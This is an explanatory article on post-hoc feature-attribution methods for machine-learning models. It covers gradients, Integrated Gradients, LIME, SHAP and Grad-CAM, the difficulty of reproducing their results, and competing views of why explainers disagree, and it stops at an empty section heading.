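# Reproducing and benchmarking post-hoc explanation methods

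## What post-hoc explanations are and what it means to reproduce one

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model made a particular prediction, produced after training and without changing the model. It is usually an attribution, which scores each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by its importance to that prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing these explanations, called explainers, since the early 2010s. Developers use them to debug models, to find out whether a model relies on something it should ignore, and to give users a reason for a decision. Published results about explainers often fail to hold when another team implements the method, the metric or the experiment.

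### The model and its score

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Training sets the parameters by working through many examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled with the object they show. Afterwards the parameters stay fixed and the model maps any new input to an output. A classifier computes one raw number per class, the logit $S_c$, which can take any value. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

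$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

An explainer needs a single number to explain, and the user's choice of number can change the attribution. For example, if two classes have logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. If a change to the input lowers the second logit to −2, the first class's probability rises to 0.98 but its logit stays the same. That change therefore gets credit in an attribution for the probability but not in one for the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason when they generated images typical of a class. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the explainer LIME, explained a probability. Practice has not converged since then, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the logit by convention in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of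 the field.

### Explainers that use gradients

In a linear model the weight on a feature shows how far the score moves when the feature moves. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one input a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights. This is the plain gradient, or saliency map, of Simonyan and colleagues:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

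For a colour image, a gradient saliency map uses the largest gradient magnitude among each pixel's colour channels. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by its signed gradient, giving $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, where $f$ is the score being explained.

Both can give no credit to an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays constant. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero, so the network's only input receives no credit for the output.

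Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image. The explainer adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $G_i(t)$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to feature $i$, taken at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in output. The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with roughly 20 to 300 gradient computations.

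SmoothGrad deals with a different defect, the speckle in raw saliency maps. It adds separate Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to each of many copies of the input and averages the absolute gradients, $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\,|\partial f(x+\epsilon)/\partial x_i|\,\big]$. The user sets the amount of noise.

Grad-CAM works further inside an image network, on the feature maps $A^k$ of a convolutional layer, which are grids of intermediate values computed between the pixels and the class score. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averages it over the grid to get one weight $\alpha_k$ per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets any negative values in the sum to zero.

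$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is a heatmap as coarse as the layer itself, which software then enlarges to the size of the image.

### Explainers that change the input

Occlusion covers part of the input and records the drop in the score, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{covered}})$. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2014 by covering parts of a photograph with a grey patch and plotting the probability of the correct class.

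LIME covers many parts at once. It divides an image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) or a text into words, switches random subsets of them off, and runs the model on each altered copy. Then it fits a linear function $g$ to the outputs by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which parts are on, and $D$ is a distance, so copies closer to the original get more weight. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions, and a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short.

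Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The features are now the players. Start with none present, add them one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ joins, and average over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Most models cannot accept an input with holes in it, so the software has to fill the holes from a baseline or from other data. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions must sum to the output, absent features must get zero, and a feature whose contribution grows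 must not lose credit. The exact sum runs over $2^d$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey put out of reach beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP gets round this with LIME's regression under a different weighting,

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ counts the parts left on. With these weights the regression returns the Shapley values exactly if it uses every subset, and estimates them if it uses a sample. LIME's own weights do not return them.

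For a model that takes a graph as input, an explainer typically returns a subgraph, the nodes and links that mattered most to the prediction, rather than a number per feature. If the graph is a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the links are bonds.

The easiest way to see how much these recipes can differ is to work through a small function by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values using $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). The other rows follow from the formulas above.

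| Explainer | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, no cap on coefficients | between ½ and 1, depending on σ | same as $x_1$ |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |

Nobody has made a mistake in any row.

### Four things to reproduce

A team may try to reproduce any of four kinds of results about explainers. The first is the explanation of a single input, which is a heatmap or list of numbers. The second is a metric score, the number that an evaluation formula assigns to an explainer, usually as an average over many inputs. The third is the ranking of several explainers by that score. The fourth is the paper's conclusion, for example that a certain explainer is good enough for chest X-rays.

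A reproduction can easily match some of a paper's scores, ranking and conclusion without matching all three. Suppose a paper reports scores of 0.62 for one explainer and 0.55 for another, and a second team obtains 0.48 and 0.41. The second team has reproduced the ranking but not the scores. Or suppose a paper concludes that no explainer in its test beats a random heatmap. A second team can reach the same conclusion even if it ranks the explainers in a completely different order.

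*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) defines reproducibility as the ability of independent investigators to reach the same conclusions by following the documentation that the original team shared. It distinguishes three degrees. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the raw output is the same, analysis reproducible if the output differs but the same analysis leads to the same interpretation, and interpretation reproducible if the output and analysis both differ but the conclusion is the same. For explainers, the outcome is the explanation, and the metric scores and rankings are part of the analysis.

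The strictest degree of reproducibility is often impossible to check because the original output is unavailable. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) cites a 2018 count in which only 4% of AI studies had shared their outcomes. A heatmap printed in a paper helps only a little, since a reader cannot recover the exact numbers from the colours.

### Rerun and re-implementation

How much a successful reproduction proves depends on what the second team started from. Gundersen sorts studies into four types by what the original investigators shared: the text alone (R1 Description), text and code (R2 Code), text and data (R3 Data), or all three (R4 Experiment). A rerun uses the original code and data, so it is R4. A re-implementation uses new code that the second team writes from the paper, either with the original data (R3) or without it (R1). Translating the original code into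 another software framework also counts as re-implementation, but it doesn't fit R1 or R3 neatly because the team can see the old code. The labels are ambiguous on their own because *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) uses R1 to mean the same implementation on the same data, which is nearly the opposite of Gundersen's R1.

Rerunning shared code is much easier than reimplementing a method. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers, with at most 40 hours of work on each. The team succeeded fully or partly with six of the seven papers that had shared code and data, and with five of the fifteen that had shared only data. The sample is small, and the papers date from 2012 to 2016. Some attempts also ended without a verdict. For one of the fifteen, a 2014 paper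 by Zeiler and Fergus, who introduced occlusion, the team ran out of time before completing any of the 20 experiments.

But a rerun also proves less, because the same code on the same data will repeat the same errors, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out. Gundersen sees little if any value in a rerun on identical hardware, where the only difference is who runs the code. A result that also holds with new code is a result about the method as the paper describes it. This is why there is interest in what *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) calls independent reproducibility, which means obtaining a paper's results without using its authors' code. This is difficult because the text rarely specifies every choice a programmer has to make. Of the 22 papers that Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce, 12 described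 their implementation ambiguously.

Researchers who study explainers also need to share the trained model. If they release their training code but not the resulting parameters, a second team that trains with a different random seed will generally get a different function. An explanation of the new model can then be correct without matching the one in the paper.

### The missing label

A bug in a re-implemented classifier usually lowers its accuracy on labeled test images, which alerts the programmer. Bugs in an explainer are harder to notice because there are no labels for how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. A buggy explainer still produces a heatmap, which may well look plausible.

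Human judgement is a poor test of whether an explanation describes what a model does. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader who expected theological vocabulary might have called this explanation wrong, though the fault was in the classifier. The held-out posts shared the quirk, so the accuracy score did not reveal the fault either. Outlines that people draw around objects are also a poor test, because a model may use pixels outside them. In one image of a butterfly that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, the attribution also picked out pixels on the leaf, which may well have contributed to the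 prediction.

The other obvious test is to remove the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the score falls. But it may fall merely because the network has never seen an image with pixels missing. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altered data from faults in the model or the explanation method, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. Axioms can be used to catch some errors. If a program for Integrated Gradients returns numbers that do not sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, something is wrong with it. A correct sum is little evidence that the split between features is right, however, because integrating along any other path from baseline to input gives the same total. The axioms also don't settle which result in the table above is best. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring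 to give $x_1$ all the credit or half of it seems "somewhat subjective". Researchers can build data or models for which the right explanation is known in advance, but for an ordinary model trained on ordinary data they have to rely on indirect criteria.

The main criterion is faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on the input explained. Faithfulness is judged against the model rather than the world, so an explanation that reveals a classifier's poor reasons for a prediction can be perfectly faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues require it only near the input, because an explanation faithful everywhere would usually have to be as complicated as the model. That leaves open what counts as near. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common explainers, including all those defined above except Grad-CAM, amount to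 fitting a simple linear model around the input, each with a different neighbourhood or measure of error. It also proves that when the model is more complex than the simple models used to explain it, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in some other.

The second criterion, stability, is how little an explanation changes when the random seed, the input or the trained model changes in a way that should not matter. Stability is easier to measure than the first criterion, since it only requires comparing explanations with each other, but an uninformative explainer can also satisfy it more easily. An explainer that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would be perfectly stable and would reveal nothing about the model.

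## Four views of why explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers in their daily work at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one explainer on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree.

The interviewees judged disagreement by which features ranked highest (usually the top five to ten), in what order and with what sign. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Sixteen also compared the ranks of two particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. The interviewees did not count a difference in the numbers alone as disagreement. Of the 25, 24 said that attributions from different explainers are not directly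 comparable, since LIME, for example, returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a probability.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Take two explanations $a$ and $b$, and let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the sets of their top $k$ features, ranked by the size of the attribution regardless of sign. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that the two sets have in common:

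$$\frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both explanations. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign, and signed-rank agreement only if rank and sign both match. The other two measures apply to any set of features that the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which for $n$ features without ties is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

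where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Suppose a model estimates the risk that a borrower will default, and two explainers return these attributions:

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | age (−0.40) | age (+0.60) |
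| 2 | debt (+0.30) | income (−0.50) |
| 3 | income (−0.20) | savings (−0.30) |
| 4 | savings (−0.10) | debt (+0.20) |

The first four measures below use the top three features, and the last two use all four.

| Measure | What matches | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | age and income are in both top-3 lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | only age has the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | only income has the same sign | 1/3 |
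| Signed-rank agreement | neither matches on both | 0 |
| Rank correlation | squared rank differences sum to 6 | 0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | four of six pairs are in the same order | 2/3 |

Krishna and colleagues treat a disagreement as non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. These two explanations therefore disagree on all six measures.

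Fixed thresholds like these don't account for agreement by chance. With only seven features, any two top-5 lists must share at least three, and two random lists have an average feature agreement of 0.71 but an average rank agreement of only 0.14. A feature agreement of 0.7 on such data is therefore no better than chance, while a rank agreement of 0.3 is about twice the chance level.

### Results on tables, text and images

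The team applied six explainers (LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) to six kinds of model. Two of their four datasets were tables. One has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, along with a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The other, German Credit, has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each table they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model. The two tree-based models have no gradients, so the team could run only LIME and KernelSHAP on them. For text they trained a network to sort news sentences by topic, and for images they used ResNet-18, a network already trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They increased the number of samples until adding more hardly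 changed the explanations, so sampling error can explain little of the disagreement they found.

For the neural network trained on the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients. Pairs with one method from each group disagreed more. Of the 15 pairs of explainers, 14 had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. Disagreement was worse on text, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

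On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each photograph, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored unit matters. This is plausible, but the two comparisons also involve different explainers. Separating the two effects would require running the same pair of explainers on both regions and pixels.

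On the tabular datasets, disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than for the logistic regression. The team tentatively suggests that a complex model is harder to approximate, so explainers are more likely to get it wrong in different ways. The number of features seems to matter less, since disagreement did not change drastically when the team added two more tabular datasets, the larger with 128 features.

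### How practitioners chose

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, what they would do when explanations conflict. Twelve of them had also taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and rated how much each pair agreed. They answered "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree" in 68% of cases. This figure doesn't estimate how often explainers conflict, because the team selected the examples, and it is unclear how. According to the main text, they chose pairs with high disagreement. According to an appendix, they chose the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of explainers, which would favor agreement.

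Participants who saw some disagreement were then asked which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. In 38% of cases they answered that it depends. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons is evidence about the network they were looking at, and intuition would have misled someone judging the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

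Fourteen participants encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them by rules of thumb, such as ease of implementation or a favourite method, and five had no clear way to do so. The other two proposed comparing the explanations with a metric. The paper's much-quoted figure that 86% of practitioners use ad hoc heuristics or are uncertain therefore comes from 12 of these 14 people.

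The study measured disagreement but left its causes to later work. There are four main views about the causes, and each could be right about some cases. The causes are hard to identify partly because "disagreement" can mean several things. Two explainers may give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, as they did in this study. One explainer may give different results when two teams run it, and two metrics may rank the same explainers differently.

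### The implementation view

On the implementation view, results differ mainly because code, defaults and reporting differ. This is the natural view for people who build toolkits, and its best argument is that an explainer's name does not specify a single program. To run LIME on a photograph, a programmer has to decide how to divide the image, what to put in place of a missing patch, how many altered copies to make and how fast a copy's weight should fall with its distance from the original. Even for the two-variable function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), changing how fast the weight falls can move LIME's attributions anywhere between ½ and 1. If a paper leaves any of these choices open, two teams can follow it faithfully and get different numbers.

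Some common implementations may also not fully carry out the intended method. Machine learning practitioners would normally tune a regression like LIME's on one part of the sample and test it on another. Han and colleagues knew of no LIME implementation that does this. Without this step, the explanation can overfit when the sample is small.

If the implementation view is right, most conflicts between published results should disappear once both teams use the same model, code and settings. The remedy would then be shared toolkits and full reporting of settings. Some evidence suggests that a complete specification brings agreement. Han and colleagues rewrote seven explainers as instances of a single formula and compared them with the versions in Meta's Captum library on 100 inputs. Each rewritten explainer gave nearly the same attributions as its Captum counterpart.

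The results of Krishna and colleagues are harder to explain by differences in implementation. A single team ran all six explainers on the same trained models and checked that the sampling had converged, and the explanations still conflicted. Different explainers perform different computations, so one could argue that nobody should expect them to match, but that argument no longer attributes the disagreement to code. The implementation view is much more plausible when two teams run what they believe to be the same explainer or metric.

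### The measurement view

When two explanations conflict and no label shows which is right, someone might use a metric to choose between them, as two of the 14 practitioners proposed. On the measurement view, this doesn't help much because the metrics are unreliable too. A typical faithfulness metric is a version of the removal test and has the same weakness, since the model may only be reacting to an unfamiliar input. The metric also needs a baseline and other settings, and there is usually no independent way to check whether these are well chosen.

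If the view is right, the ranking of explainers should change with the metric even when the code, model and data stay fixed. Han and colleagues observed this with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For each explainer, they altered the $k$ features with the lowest attributions and recorded the change in the prediction. A small change counts in the explainer's favour, since those features were supposed to be unimportant. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

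A sceptic about metrics could reasonably conclude that the winner of a benchmark built on either version of the test would have depended on an arbitrary choice. Researchers would then have to test the metrics themselves, which is called meta-evaluation, before ranking any explainers. But we would also expect the reversal if both versions of the test work properly and measure different things, which is how Han and colleagues interpret it.

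### The specification view

According to the specification view, explainers and metrics measure different things, and their users rarely state what they want to measure. For example, for the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 6), the plain gradient is (3, 1), which ranks $x_1$ first. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion, with zero as the baseline, all give (3, 6), which ranks $x_2$ first. Both attributions are exactly right, because a unit increase in $x_1$ would raise the output more than a unit increase in $x_2$, but setting $x_2$ to zero would lower the output more than setting $x_1$ to zero.

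The account that Han and colleagues give of explainers, as simple functions $g$ fitted to the model $f$ around an input $x_0$, generalises this:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple functions allowed, $\xi$ is a random perturbation and $x_\xi$ is the perturbed input. The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of perturbations defines the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$. For the eight explainers they study, $\mathcal{G}$ consists of linear functions $g(x) = w \cdot x$, and the weights $w$ are the attributions. Some of the eight use squared error, $(f(x_\xi) - g(\xi))^2$. The rest use a gradient-matching loss, which compares slopes instead of outputs:

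$$\ell = \big\|\nabla_\xi f(x_\xi) - \nabla_\xi g(\xi)\big\|^2$$

SmoothGrad is the easiest case to derive. Let $\xi$ be Gaussian noise added to the input. The gradient of $g$ is $w$ everywhere, so we want the $w$ that minimizes the average squared distance to the gradients $\nabla f(x_0 + \xi)$. That $w$ is their mean, $w = \mathbb{E}_\xi[\nabla f(x_0 + \xi)]$, which is SmoothGrad with the signs kept. As the noise approaches zero, $w$ approaches the plain gradient at $x_0$.

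For Integrated Gradients, let $\xi$ be a factor between 0 and 1 that scales the input. By the chain rule, the slope of $f$ with respect to the scaling is the gradient multiplied by the value of each feature. The best weights are again a mean, $w = x_0 \odot \mathbb{E}_\xi[\nabla f(\xi x_0)]$, where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. This is the Integrated Gradients formula with a baseline of zero. If $\xi$ stays close to 1, the result is gradient times input.

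The three explainers that set features to zero (LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion) use squared error. The eighth explainer, C-LIME, is a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise instead of setting features to zero.

| Explainer | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | gradient matching |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | squared error |
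| Integrated Gradients | input scaled by 0 to 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | input scaled by just under 1 | gradient matching |
| LIME | random features set to zero, LIME's weights | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, Shapley weights | squared error |
| Occlusion | one feature set to zero | squared error |

The framework does not cover Grad-CAM. It also does not cover gradient methods that discard signs, because a function with only positive weights cannot match a model that has negative ones.

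For a linear model with weights $w$, the three explainers that add noise return $w$, and the other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This explains the pattern in the COMPAS results, where the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, and explainers from different groups conflicted. It fits the text results less well, because gradient times input and the plain gradient had a feature agreement of 0.61, one of the higher values, although they belong to different groups. This result is consistent with the framework, since the models were not linear, but the framework cannot be used to predict how far two explainers will diverge on a particular non-linear model.

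Han and colleagues prove that no explanation of a complex model fits well in every neighbourhood, and they give a minimum size for the error. They call this result a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the largest error that the best simple function makes over the whole input space. Then for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood of an input $x_0$, there is another neighbourhood of $x_0$ in which its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof uses the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation's error is largest. This line counts as a neighbourhood of $x_0$, and the error at its far end is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ because no simple function has a smaller worst error.

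For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 3, and explain it at $x_0 = 1$ with a straight line. The tangent, $2x - 1$, is off by at most 0.01 within 0.1 of $x_0$. The best straight line for the whole range, $2x + 1$, is off by up to 2, so $d(f, \mathcal{G}) = 2$. In the neighbourhood from 1 to 3, the tangent is off by up to 4.

The theorem requires that the loss be zero only when $f$ and $g$ match throughout the neighbourhood (gradient matching also allows a constant difference), but it allows any model and any data. If the model is itself one of the simple functions, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Its main weakness is that a "neighbourhood" can be a line running to the far end of the input space. A user who only cares about small changes to a loan application loses nothing if the explanation fails for applicants unlike any the bank has seen. The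 theorem still establishes that an explanation can be best only for a stated neighbourhood and loss.

If the specification view is right, conflicts should follow from what each explainer computes, and should stop mattering once users state their question. Han and colleagues propose choosing an explainer that returns the model itself when the model is simple enough to be its own explanation. For continuous features this favours the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, and for binary features it favours LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. But the rule works only if the user of a linear model wants its weights. A borrower who asks how much her debt added to her risk score wants the weight multiplied by the debt, so the explainers that fail the rule give her a better answer.

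### The rejection view: Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanation is the wrong tool whenever a prediction can seriously affect someone's life. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Her central argument is that an explanation of such a model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, one could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

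Her second argument is that an explanation can match a model's predictions without describing how the model reached them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be non-linear in age, so a linear stand-in could give weight to race, which is correlated with age and criminal history, even if COMPAS never uses it. She also criticises saliency maps for leaving out too much. In one of her examples, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "flute" in the same photograph look almost the same.

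Rudin's alternative is to train models that people can read. She gives one for the task that COMPAS performs:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if he or she is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The CORELS algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that complicated models usually have no significant advantage in accuracy on tables of meaningful features. In her project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and interpretable results led to better data and therefore better predictions. She proposes a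 rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal with the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that such a rule would rarely, if ever, allow one.

On this view, conflicts between explainers are unsurprising, because imperfect approximations of a complicated function will have errors in different places. But explanations can conflict without any of them being wrong, as the linear example shows.

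The argument that explanations must be wrong is also weaker for explanations of single predictions. A network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear, so around almost any input there is a region in which the gradient describes the network's behaviour exactly. The gradient is far simpler than the network and could not replace it, but it is correct within that region. The user has no indication of how large the region is, however, and this seems to me a better objection than Rudin's.

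Rudin's practical case depends on whether accurate interpretable models exist. She had not come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box, though most of her examples use tabular data. Krishna and colleagues write that deep networks often outperform simpler models. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision, and she hopes to build some interpretability into them there. She also accepts that explanations can be useful for finding faults. One network for reading X-rays relied on the word "portable" printed on the image, and she wrote that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem.

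### The rejection view: impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the rejection view mathematical support, but only for explainers that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete means that the attributions sum to the model's output on the input minus its average output over one or more baseline inputs. Integrated Gradients was designed to have this property with a single baseline, $x'$. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

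Bilodeau and colleagues prove that when an explainer is complete and linear, no rule based only on its attribution can guarantee better results than a coin toss at telling whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower a model's output. They measure a rule by two success rates, one for models whose output rises and one for models whose output falls, and take the worst case over all the models in each group. The two rates sum to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves by scoring 0.5 on each.

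A model with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare $f(x) = x$ with a function that rises as $3x$ until $x = \tfrac12$ and then falls as $2 - x$. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, even though the first function is rising near the input and the second is falling. Linearity extends this to models with many features, since if a model ignores every feature except one, that feature must receive the same attribution as it would in the one-feature model.

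The proof assumes that features vary continuously around the input and that at least some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user has in mind. It also assumes that the class of models includes functions that behave in either way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, one can use the gradient to determine without error whether the output is sensitive to a feature. In the one-variable network that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against the gradient, the gradient's zero is the right answer for someone who asks what a small change at $x = 2$ would do, and the 1 from Integrated Gradients is misleading.

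Bilodeau and colleagues give two responses to the objection that a worst case over all possible models may have little to do with the networks people train. First, they show that for simple functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time under mild conditions. Second, they train ten networks on each of eight real datasets and compare the attributions with how the output changes when a feature moves by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. On simple tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, every explainer was comparable to guessing, but the features were single pixels, and people who look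 at heatmaps usually care about regions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem relies on complicated functions with many linear pieces and suggests no solution. It gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for attributions to groups of features rather than single features. It proposes a network designed to produce these group attributions itself, which is closer to Rudin's proposal than to a defence of post-hoc explanation.

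Bilodeau and colleagues don't reject explanation. They recommend that users define the task concretely and then query the model many times with altered inputs, which they found can outperform more complex explainers. This advice is at least as much an argument for the specification view. Their warning applies to inferences like the one in a clinical-trial analysis they cite, which concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. A complete and linear attribution can't support that inference without further assumptions.

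### Questions that would separate the views

The implementation view explains published differences if they mostly disappear when two teams run the same explainer on the same trained model with matched settings. If the conclusions still conflict, the disagreement has another cause.

The measurement and specification views both predict that rankings will change when the metric changes, so a reversal alone doesn't show which is right. Comparing metrics that alter the input in the same way and are meant to measure the same property would be more informative. If the specification view is right, these metrics should largely agree. If they don't, some of them probably measure the property poorly.

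Models with a known correct explanation allow a more direct test. If an explainer suited to the question recovers that explanation, the general case for rejecting explanation methods is weaker, at least for models of that kind. Researchers can then check whether the metrics score that explainer highest, as dependable metrics should.

Disagreements after retraining are harder to interpret. If a network is retrained to the same accuracy, its attributions can change because the explainer is unreliable or because the new network computes something different, and only the first is a reason to reject the explainer. It is also unclear whether users can learn anything from an attribution that they could not learn more reliably by querying the model or by training one they can interpret directly.

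## Why two implementations of one method give different explanations

The formula for an explainer usually leaves several choices to whoever writes the code. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, which outputs 6 at the input (2, 3), illustrates the effects of most of these choices. The slope with respect to each feature is the value of the other feature, so the plain gradient is (3, 2) and ranks $x_1$ first.

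### Baselines and background data

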